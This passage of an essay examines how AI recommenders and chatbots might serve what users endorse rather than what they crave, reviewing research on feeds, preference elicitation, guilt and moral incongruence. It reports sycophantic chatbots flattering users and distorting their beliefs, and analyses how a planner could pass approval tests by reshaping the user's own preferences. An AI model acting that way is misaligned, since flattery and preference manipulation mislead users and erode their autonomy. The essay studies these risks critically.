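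In the interviews, 20 people aged 19 to 24 each built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three invented users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their rankings resembled a popularity ranking even less than a random order would. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value, and five mentioned entertainment. Most were more satisfied with the feed they had built than with the one ranked by popularity, which one participant called a "war zone".

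Kim and colleagues used invented users so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. But this changes the question to what someone else ought to see. A father who packs an apple in his daughter's lunchbox may still want crisps in his own. Nobody used the feeds afterwards, so the study is evidence of people's standards, but not of whether they would be better off if a system applied them.

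Four of the 20 people built feeds much like the popular one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which news sources were reliable. Their feeds would have misled a system that inferred people's values from what they build.

### Flattery that users like

With chatbots, the pleasure in question is often being told one is right. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it excessively agrees with, flatters or validates its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

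The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were for those who received support.

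| Rating | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those written after a supportive reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

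These results show that people can like advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, but they don't show how flattery compares with balanced advice. According to the instructions in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disapproving chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it could be as one-sided as the flattering one. The conflicts in these chats were also deliberately ambiguous, and some people who declined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The only evidence for the "dependence" in the title is that people said, after one session, that they would come back.

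Some of the harm also falls on the friend who never gets an apology. That is a moral reason against flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattered user is worse off. Losing a friend would usually be bad for the user on any of the four views, but the researchers measured what people intended to do and did not track what happened to their friendships.

Other experiments suggest that people like some flattery without wanting ever more of it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

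Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to the appeal of sycophancy. They gave 1,500 people decisions to make, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the choice a person was leaning towards than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered. When they instructed it to flatter more, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

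*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found that making a chatbot more flattering than its ordinary version did not improve its ratings. About 400 people either discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. They rated a version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. In separate tests, the accuracy-first version gave correct answers 82% of the time when a user pressed it to change its answer, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. The emails people wrote with each version were of similar quality.

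People who prefer replies that agree with the user aren't always choosing flattery, since the user is sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings of chatbot replies, of the kind developers use in training. The replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Training a chatbot to disagree more in general would sometimes make it less accurate.

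### Whether users disown the flattery

Flattery counts as unendorsed enjoyment only if the user, on reflection, disapproves of enjoying it. Most participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues could not disapprove, because they did not know that the chatbot was flattering them. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". After the live chats, the researchers disclosed that they had assigned the chatbot its stance, but the paper does not report that they asked participants whether they still valued its answers, so the disapproval in the paper is the researchers' own.

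This separates flattered users from Dana, who knows exactly what she is watching. A user who enjoys praise because she thinks it is honest has approved of something she isn't getting. By Sumner's standard her satisfaction is uninformed, which is a good reason to discount it. But she wouldn't necessarily disown the pleasure if she knew. She might decide that she wanted support after a bad week, whether or not it was honest.

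Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The low ratings for the accurate chatbot may therefore reflect a gap between people's ideals and their actual preferences. But the survey respondents were not the people who rated the chatbot, and someone can want the truth and still dislike how a chatbot delivers it.

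Better evidence comes from users who notice the flattery. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others defended the flattery, including one who worked in mental wellness and described the chatbot's affirmation as healing for people in distress. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when assistants became too affirming, and again when the assistants turned cold.

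*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to measuring users' own regret. It examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably. Ratings were lower where the transcript suggested that Claude had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions, and many of those transcripts contained signs of regret. When users had only come to believe something false, no such regret lowered the ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed that it was false. The evidence is partly circular, since the researchers used signs of regret to identify some of the distorted conversations. It also covers only regret that users expressed in the chat.

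Other users knowingly endorse the affirmation. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, one participant objected that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear" and never questions a person's behaviour. But several others valued the affirmation, often because they had few people to turn to. A transgender participant said that looking for affirming resources elsewhere could be slow and disheartening, and that some of the material was transphobic.

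In a more direct test, researchers would contact users a week after a conversation, tell them how the developer had instructed the chatbot, and ask whether they wanted the same kind of answer next time. The researchers would have to ask about different topics separately, because the same person might want a chatbot to affirm her identity without argument but tell her plainly that she owes her sister an apology.

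## How an AI system could learn what someone endorses

Contacting users a week later is slow, and many would ignore the message. Clicks and viewing time are very easy to collect, so developers have a strong reason to rely on them. But suppose Dana and her neighbour Priya both watch two episodes every weeknight and always let the next one start. Priya thinks this is a fine way to end the day, while Dana wishes she wanted to do something else. Their viewing records are identical, so a program that uses only those records can't tell them apart, however well it predicts what they will watch next. This is why Brown thinks a recommender that aimed at volitional alignment could hardly avoid asking people what they want it to recommend.

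More detailed viewing records might help a little. Dana may close the app abruptly at midnight because she regrets watching, but Priya may do the same because she is tired. To learn which habits go with regret, a developer would first have to ask some people whether they regret their viewing.

### Two selves and one remote control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that viewing time can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

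In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the same time.
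- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The reflective self gains *v* − *W* from each item until it has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. From then on the items are worth nothing to it, and the user loses *W* on each one until the impulsive self lets go. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. So for a whole visit:

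average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
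| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

As a company makes its feed more moreish, it moves down the first four rows. It sees viewing double, but the value to the user falls to zero. If *p* rises above 0.8, a visit does the user more harm than good, so the reflective self stops opening the app and viewing drops from eight items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users suddenly quit. The company also can't distinguish the user in the third row from the user in the last, because both watch seven items.

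Moreish items aren't always bad for the user, since they may also be better. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised an item's value from 2 to 2.5, the visit would be worth 5 instead of 4.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which Sugden would dispute. It also counts as a loss every item after the reflective self has had enough, even if the user is laughing at it, whereas a hedonist would count that enjoyment as a benefit.

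If the model is right, though, one survey question can separate users whose viewing looks the same. Suppose two people each watched seven items, and the company asks how many they had wanted to watch. One says four, so she watched three too many, which implies that *p* is 0.75. The other says seven, which implies that *p* is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than viewing records, so they suggest using the answers to find out where viewing time is a poor guide to what users want. They also warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because a company could do that by driving users away.

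### Asking people while they scroll

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people write down what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. As they scroll, the extension asks whether a borderline video fits what they wrote. It suggests a new preference when they dislike a video, and it occasionally summarises what they have been watching. It hides and inserts videos in the feed. It also searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's own algorithm, which responds to this activity, offers more of them.

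Eight people used the full version for ten days. Another seven used a version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again. People with the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one refinement in total, and one of the seven forgot the system existed. Videos people had asked for made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the other. But the full version also steered YouTube in the background nearly four times as often, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

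The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they saw of what they had asked to avoid. Both versions hid such videos, so this result provides little evidence about the value of asking.

Most of what people wrote expressed first-order desires, such as "Beatles History" and "Champions League". The videos they asked to avoid were mostly AI-generated, low-quality or violent, and they may never have enjoyed them. To learn which enjoyment people don't endorse, the extension would have to ask about videos they watch to the end. It could tell Dana that she has watched six dating shows this week and ask whether she is happy to go on wanting them.

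### Talking it through

Dana may not have an answer ready. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tests a system that helps people work out their answer and then builds a personal reward model, a program that scores behaviour as that person would.

In the first study, 21 people watched a character gather apples on a small farm it shared with three others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system showed each person a few contrasting examples and asked for a judgement with reasons. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. People replied, and could start again if they had changed their minds. Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. It used the whole conversation, which took 16 minutes on average, to judge new examples. In the second study, nine people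 did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to endanger.

The researchers compared the system's judgements with each person's own. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| How the system learned | Respect on the farm | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Guided dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Simple neural network trained on 30 of the person's answers | 59% | 79% |
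| Simple neural network trained on everyone's answers | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue worked best for respect, on which people disagreed more, and it needed only four examples from each person. For the car dilemmas, 30 plain answers worked better than the dialogue. The researchers used GPT-3.5, so a similar dialogue might do considerably better with today's much stronger models.

Neither study was about people's own pleasures, but a planner could adapt the method. It could remind Dana of an evening when she watched two episodes with her sister and another when she watched five alone before a deadline, and ask which she was glad of. It might guess that she objects to watching alone, and she might reply that the deadline was the problem, which it could not learn from a single rating of "dating shows".

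The planner's guess might also give her an objection she didn't already have. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested alternatives. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But participants judged the test examples after the dialogue, so the system was partly predicting opinions that it had helped to form. Some of its advantage over the version without dialogue may come from this influence.

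### Inferring motives from screenshots

Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer people's motives without asking them. The system takes screenshots of someone's computer for several days, and an AI model turns them into notes on what the person did. A second model links the notes into guesses about the person's motives each day, then links those into guesses about motives that last across days. One note can support several guesses. For example, someone who spends a morning on minor paperwork may have taken on too much, or may be avoiding a harder task.

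Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mostly recorded facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the new system 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the earlier one. They rated its statements slightly less accurate, at 1.30 against 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 12 people rated actions an AI agent proposed for them. Actions guided by the inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions guided only by the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

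One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about her. Her agreement is encouraging, but people can't easily check a claim about a motive they hadn't noticed, and they may accept it because it sounds perceptive.

Knowing someone's motive also doesn't show whether she endorses acting on it. The system might work out that Dana watches dating shows to recover from difficult meetings, but she could consider this a sensible remedy or a bad habit. The system treated one participant's time cooking with friends as harmful to his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but disagreed that this was a problem. Even so, the system's statement led him to wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" Another participant found that some statements were true of her only during spring break, when the system had observed her.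 Zhao and colleagues accept that outside observation will always miss some context, and suggest letting users contribute to the conclusions.

### Asking people to predict their own ratings

People know things about themselves that their records don't contain. The film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, with the ratings the same people gave at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the researchers' stronger recommenders, which were trained on up to 33 million ratings.

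Adding a member's guess to all the information the recommenders used cut the average squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace this guess, so a planner would have to ask about tonight's show in particular, and members ignored 98.8% of the questions they were asked. But at predicting which of two films a member would prefer, the stronger recommenders did not differ significantly from the member. On old films with many ratings, they did as well as the member or better.

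A star rating measures how much someone liked a film, not whether they endorse liking it. Dana could correctly predict that she will give five stars to a film she wishes she didn't enjoy. A planner could adapt the method by asking her at noon whether she will be glad the next day that she watched the film, then asking the next day whether she is. People may be worse at predicting this than at predicting their ratings. The film guesses were almost exactly right on average, but dieters in Chun and colleagues' restaurant study expected much more regret about dessert than other dieters reported after eating it.

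### The wish to look good

The wording of a question can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. People's preferences also vary with whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Dana might tell the planner yes if asked whether she would like to read more, and no if asked whether she would give up her show to do so.

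The greater danger with guilty pleasures is that people describe the ideals they think they ought to have. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and it may be one reason the ideals that Khambatta and colleagues recorded were so similar.

A small exaggeration can change what the planner does. Under the sliding discount described earlier, Dana would get the novel instead of the show if she rated her disapproval 5 rather than 4 to sound more serious.

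The bias can also work the other way. Among friends who love dating shows, Dana might hide her disapproval to avoid seeming snobbish. Private answers would help in both cases, but Dana might still adjust hers to think well of herself, or to impress a planner that talks like a person.

Developers can look for signs that an ideal matters to someone when nobody is watching. One sign is that she gives something up for it, as the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did when they kept limits on their own screen time. Developers can compare such behaviour with what she says she wants, but a failure to act isn't proof that she is insincere. Someone who never limits her viewing of a show may sincerely wish she wanted it less and just doubt that a limit would help.

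### Letting the later self judge

So far the question has been what Dana endorses now. A planner that arranges her evenings for months may also change what she endorses later, and Kanwal and Tran propose a formal test for systems of this kind. It applies to a system's policy, meaning the rule by which it decides what to do, and uses these symbols:

- τ is the whole path from start to finish. It includes what the system does and how it presents options, as well as the person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences at each step.
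- *T* is the time at which the path ends and the person judges it.
- θ*_T* is the person's preferences at that time.
- *D*(τ; θ*_T*) is how dissatisfied she is with the path, judged by those preferences. It is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better.
- ε is the most dissatisfaction that the developer will tolerate.

The policy is acceptable only if *D*(τ; θ*_T*) ≤ ε. This test would rule out a policy that gave Dana what she craved every night and left her full of regret by June. Among the policies that pass this and several other tests, the system looks for the one it estimates will do most for the person's wellbeing.

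But a planner can also pass by changing the person who judges. Suppose ε is 1 and there are three ways to fill Dana's evenings from January to June. The last column shows how dissatisfied she would be in January if she could see what was coming.

| Planner's approach | Dana's dissatisfaction in June | Dana's dissatisfaction in January |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes shows and novels, and her tastes hardly change | 2 | 2 |
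| Plays shows every night until she stops disapproving | 0 | 7 |
| Offers only novels until she despises the show | 0 | 5 |

The first planner fails because it leaves intact the standards by which Dana finds fault with it. The other two pass, although they push her in opposite directions. If a company trains its planner on the answers users give in June, the training will favour whatever makes users approve, even if no developer intends this. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that satisfy wants they helped to create.

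### Whether safeguards can protect the verdict

Kanwal and Tran would therefore also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences. At each step, the developer compares the person's likely preferences under the system with their likely preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. One limit caps the gap at each step, and another caps the total gap over the whole period.

Suppose Dana's taste for novels would stay at 4 without the planner. The developer checks her taste monthly and allows it to differ from 4 by up to 2 in any month and by a total of 6 across the monthly checks. A planner that lowers her taste to 2 in January and keeps it there until June fails, because the gaps total 12. If it waits until June to lower her taste, the total is only 2 and it passes, and Dana then judges the past six months by her altered taste. Kanwal and Tran describe the monthly cap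 as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap, so it allows a sudden change within the cap. A tighter cap would prevent this, but would also stop the planner from helping someone acquire a taste she wanted.

The choice of baseline matters too. Without the planner, Dana would still be influenced by friends, advertisements and a streaming service that starts the next episode automatically. Kanwal and Tran concede that using no intervention as the baseline is a poor safeguard when someone's preferences already reflect something harmful, such as addiction.

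Another safeguard forbids the system from adding to the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop the planner from falsely telling Dana that novels will ruin her sleep. It wouldn't stop months of dating shows from changing her taste, since that requires no false statement.

Another of the paper's requirements is that systems limit the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. On its own, this could make things worse, because a system could end the conflict by wearing down Dana's disapproval instead of her craving. A more useful requirement here is that a system keep someone's options open when it is unsure what she wants. The planner would then keep offering novels often enough for Dana not to lose the habit of reading.

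A stricter approach would let every version of Dana object. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from Carroll and colleagues, under which a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences considered. If both January's and June's preferences are considered, a planner could not meet the criterion just by winning over June's Dana. But doing nothing always meets the criterion, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the criterion would often recommend this. Giving the earlier self a veto would also block changes that people are later glad of. Ellie House, the journalist in Brown's example, might not have agreed in advance to recommendations that would change how she saw herself.

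Kanwal and Tran only sketch these safeguards, leaving open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and where to set each limit. A system can't observe preferences directly, so every limit would depend on error-prone methods like the dialogue and the screenshots.

A developer could get firmer evidence of influence by randomly choosing some willing users to wait six months for the planner. If approval of dating shows rose only among those who had it, the planner probably caused the rise. The developer could then tell those users so and, after a few weeks without the planner, ask whether they still approve of the shows. If their approval faded in those weeks, it would have depended on the planner's nightly suggestions. If it lasted, the developer would still have to decide whether the planner had helped Dana find something she likes or had weakened a standard she cared about, and Dana's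 approval in June wouldn't show which.

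## Easing the guilt or cutting back the pleasure

If Dana's planner can change what she approves of over six months, it can end the conflict between her enjoyment and her guilt in two ways. It can help her stop feeling guilty about the dating show, or help her watch it and want it less.

A planner that maximises her net affect will prefer easing her guilt to removing her taste for the show. The show currently scores 3 (7 for pleasure minus 4 for guilt) and the novel scores 4, so her best evening scores 4. Without the guilt, the show would score 7. If the planner instead removed her taste for the show, she would read the novel and still score 4. Removing the taste could match removing the guilt only if she also came to enjoy novels at 7.

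A planner that serves Dana's present verdict will prefer the novel. If her disapproval cancels the value of the show, the novel scores 4 and the show scores 0. Easing her guilt doesn't change these scores, because she could stop feeling bad about the show and still think she should spend her evenings differently. This planner would rather weaken her craving for the show, so that she can read without a struggle.

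Neither easing the guilt nor cutting back the pleasure is safe as a general rule. If a man enjoys reading his partner's private messages and feels guilty about it, a planner that prefers to ease guilt would soothe him while he went on spying. A planner that prefers to cut back the pleasure would help a woman with an eating disorder eat less if she enjoyed her lunch but then felt guilty and sincerely believed she should have skipped it.

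### Pornography and moral disapproval

Pornography is the best-studied case, because many people use it while believing it is morally wrong. Psychologists call this conflict, and the distress that follows, moral incongruence. In *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, Grubbs, Perry and colleagues (2019) proposed that people come to see their pornography use as a problem in two ways. Some have lost control of it, while others have not but disapprove of their use and may take their distress as a sign of addiction.

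The researchers pooled earlier studies to see what goes with self-reported problems, such as feeling addicted or unable to stop.

| Measured among pornography users | Correlation with self-reported problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval of pornography | 0.58 | 3,408 |
| Religiousness | 0.30 | 6,642 |
| Amount or frequency of use | 0.27 | 5,192 |

Taken at face value, disapproval accounts for about 34% of the variation in reported problems, and amount of use accounts for about 7%. But five of the seven samples behind the 34% figure came from Grubbs's own studies, and all seven used a questionnaire that counts distress about using pornography as part of the problem. People who disapprove of pornography are likely to report such distress, so part of the correlation comes from how the questionnaire measures problems.

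Other results are harder to explain that way. Among 146 students and 211 adults, disapproval of pornography at the start predicted reported problems a year later (correlations of 0.46 and 0.61), but the amount they used at the start did not. Feeling addicted also did not predict how much they used later, which is odd if the feeling accurately reflects lost control. In a national survey that followed people for six years, pornography use was associated with worsening depressive symptoms only among men who disapproved of it.

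*Addiction or Transgression?* (Grubbs, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in an American sample of 2,519 people. Religious people used less pornography, but their use was more closely tied to calling themselves addicted. These findings don't prove that disapproval causes the problems. *Moral Incongruence and Compulsive Sexual Behavior* (Grubbs, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) followed a group that began with 850 people and found that use, disapproval and self-reported compulsivity changed together over a year.

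### Later tests of the model

Ince, Tiego and colleagues (2025), in *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence*, surveyed 1,356 American and 944 British men who used pornography. They grouped the men by how often they used it, how religious they were, how wrong they thought it was and how much trouble they reported with it, including difficulty controlling their use. The comparison below covers four of the groups. The distress score covers depression, anxiety and stress in general. The percentages are of men who had sought or considered treatment for their pornography use.

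| Group | US: distress | US: treatment | UK: distress | UK: treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder problems, little disapproval | 6.53 | 8% | 5.96 | 4% |
| Milder problems, religious disapproval | 6.33 | 8% | 5.54 | 10% |
| Serious problems, little disapproval | 11.55 | 30% | 11.93 | 46% |
| Serious problems, religious disapproval | 13.54 | 48% | 10.38 | 37% |

Among men with milder problems, those who disapproved were no more distressed than those who did not. Men with serious problems scored about 5 to 7 points higher on distress, whether or not they disapproved. Ince and colleagues conclude that religious disapproval by itself does not usually lead to much distress or a wish for treatment.

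That conclusion may go too far. A man can feel guilty every time he watches without being depressed or anxious otherwise, and a general distress score would miss that guilt. The grouping also relied on men's own reports of lost control, and the 2019 model predicts that disapproval makes men more likely to report it. The American results fit that prediction. Men with both serious problems and religious disapproval used pornography less often than men with serious problems alone, yet they reported worse problems and more distress. The British men did not show this pattern.

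In studies covering more countries, the amount of use plays a larger role. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 66,994 people across 34 countries. Frequency of use was moderately to strongly linked to problems and self-described addiction, while religiosity was only weakly linked to them. The link with frequency was stronger among people who disapproved more, so the same amount of viewing seems to trouble them more. The weak link with religiosity doesn't contradict the 2019 figure for disapproval, since many religious people do not condemn pornography and some secular people do.

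An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (Bőthe, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2025), sorted people into six groups. Two were at increased risk of problematic use, one with some moral disapproval and one without.

Mood and temperament matter as well. Bőthe, Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the most robust predictors of problematic pornography use*, listed stress relief, loneliness and the wish to avoid unpleasant emotions as predictors, alongside frequency of use and moral incongruence. Huţul, Huţul and colleagues (2026), in *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, found that impulsivity and difficulty managing emotions were related to distress and self-described addiction among 1,620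 Romanians. Their analysis left out moral disapproval, so it can't show whether disapproval matters more or less than these traits.

A user who tells an assistant that he is addicted to pornography is saying that he is troubled, but not how much he watches. If the assistant takes "addicted" literally, it might send someone who watches for ten minutes a month to an addiction programme. If it attributes the distress entirely to shame, it might reassure someone who is about to lose his job over his viewing. It would learn more by asking whether he has tried and failed to stop, and what problems the habit has caused.

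These findings apply less directly to dating shows. Togans and McConnell found that people do not generally see their guilty pleasures in moral terms, so Dana's guilt may be weaker than a believer's and easier to reduce.

### The rule in the ICD-11

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which can cover pornography use. According to the definition reproduced by the Reward Foundation, a campaigning charity, the person must have failed to control intense sexual impulses over an extended period, such as six months or more. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significantly impair the person's life. Distress that is "entirely related to moral judgments and disapproval" is not enough for a diagnosis.

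Because of the word "entirely", a man whose faith forbids pornography may still qualify if he has repeatedly missed work after failing to stop watching it. He doesn't qualify if he watches once a month and suffers only because of his faith. The accompanying guidance also bars a diagnosis based on how often someone has sexual urges or acts on them, according to GCP.Network, a site for clinicians, so someone who watches every day without losing control or suffering for it has no disorder.

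In a passage quoted by NoFap, a support network for people trying to give up pornography, the guidance also says that people who disapprove of their own behaviour may call themselves "sex addicts", and that clinicians should examine such claims carefully.

The rule settles only whether someone has this disorder. The man who watches once a month may still be miserable and want help. His doctor can agree that he isn't ill without deciding whether he should change his habits or his beliefs.

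### Treating the conduct, the shame or the conflict

Clinicians disagree about how to treat such clients. In the 2019 paper, Grubbs and colleagues recommend changing behaviour when use is excessive. When the trouble comes from moral conflict, they recommend resolving the conflict without encouraging the client to think that pornography use is itself an illness. That can mean reducing his shame, helping him live by his values, or examining the moral judgements that cause the distress.

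Ince and colleagues suggest acceptance and commitment therapy for moral conflict, cognitive behavioural therapy for loss of control, and a combination for clients with both problems. They did not test these treatments. Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to notice painful thoughts without fighting or obeying them, and to act on what they value. A client might learn to let the thought "I'm an addict" pass while also watching less.

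Others doubt that the two problems are so easy to separate. *Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, a commentary on the 2019 paper, asks in its subtitle whether they are as distinct as suggested. The 2019 paper itself concedes that repeatedly doing something one finds morally distressing could be a failure of self-control. Huţul and colleagues also advise clinicians to assess impulsivity and emotional difficulties instead of relying on moral explanations alone.

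The mixed case appears to be common in the data from Ince and colleagues. In the three groups with serious problems, religious disapproval or both, 154 men had sought or considered treatment. Of these, 73 had both, 68 had serious problems with little disapproval, and only 13 had religious disapproval with milder problems. For nearly half of these men, a therapist who treated only the shame or only the conduct would leave part of the problem untreated.

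NoFap insists that pornography addiction has nothing to do with religion, and reports that only 14% of its users gave religious reasons for joining. NoFap has an interest in the answer, and the figure doesn't rule out moral objections among the other 86%, who may object to pornography on feminist grounds, for example. *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* adds that people may absorb disapproval from society.

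Religious clients can object when a therapist treats their values as the problem. Suppose a Catholic asks for help to stop watching pornography, and the therapist instead works on his disapproval until it no longer distresses him. He would think the therapist had treated the wrong thing, because he sees the watching as a lapse and the guilt as the right response to it. Few therapists would try to talk a vegetarian out of vegetarianism if she asked for help because she kept eating bacon.

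This is a good objection to changing someone's values without being asked, but not to relieving the rest of his distress. The therapist can tell him that watching twice a month is not evidence of addiction, and can help him stop thinking of himself as disgusting, without challenging his belief that pornography is wrong. An assistant could do the same, but it shouldn't tell him that his church is mistaken about sex when he asked for a website blocker.

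### The case for easing guilt

In *Replacing Guilt*, an essay series he began in 2015, Nate Soares argues that guilt is a poor motivator. He compares it to a threat, which works only if it rarely has to be carried out. Someone who feels guilty week after week suffers the guilt without being deterred by it. Soares suggests studying a repeated lapse to find out what triggers it, and acting on what one cares about instead of out of obligation.

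Dana seems to be in this position. If she watches for two hours on 100 evenings a year, with guilt at 4 throughout, she accumulates 800 points of guilt without watching any less. The studies of guilt and self-control described earlier gave no good reason to expect more guilt to help. Soares's advice doesn't require her to lower her standards, though. She could stop punishing herself and still decide to read, perhaps after noticing that she watches the show only when she gets home late.

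Research on self-compassion, which means treating one's own failures as kindly as a friend's, supports the idea that people can feel better without becoming complacent. *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) reports experiments in which people who thought compassionately about a recent wrong they had done were more motivated to make amends and avoid repeating it than people in comparison groups. Students encouraged to be self-compassionate after failing a difficult test also studied longer for the next one.

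*Self-Compassion Interventions and Psychosocial Outcomes* (Ferrari, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 27 randomised trials of self-compassion training. Compared with control groups, the training reduced depression by 0.66 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.57 and self-criticism by 0.56. An effect of 0.66 means the average person who had the training ended up less depressed than about 75% of the control group. The effect on eating behaviour was much larger, at 1.76, but was based on few participants.

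These benefits are substantial, but the trials were about distress, not guilty pleasures specifically. A fall in self-criticism doesn't show whether people kept the standards they had been failing to meet. If Dana had the training, she might read more because she no longer dreaded failing, or she might watch more because she no longer felt bad about it.

### Guilt as a signal and a motive for repair

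Guilt can also make people notice that they have done something wrong and lead them to put it right. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, studied 476 jail inmates and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release. Proneness to shame had no such straightforward benefit. The finding concerns crime and people's lasting proneness to guilt, so it is weak evidence on whether feeling briefly guilty about watching television does any good. But it does count against a general policy of having AI systems remove any guilt they detect.

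The flattering chatbots described earlier illustrate the danger of easing guilt, because people were less likely to apologise after a supportive chat than after a disapproving one. If someone has hurt a friend and a chatbot eases his guilt before he has apologised, he feels better at the friend's expense.

Breines and Chen's results suggest that self-compassion is compatible with making amends. An assistant can tell a man who read his partner's messages that one bad act doesn't make him a monster, and that he should stop reading them and tell her what he did. It shouldn't tell him that everybody does it.

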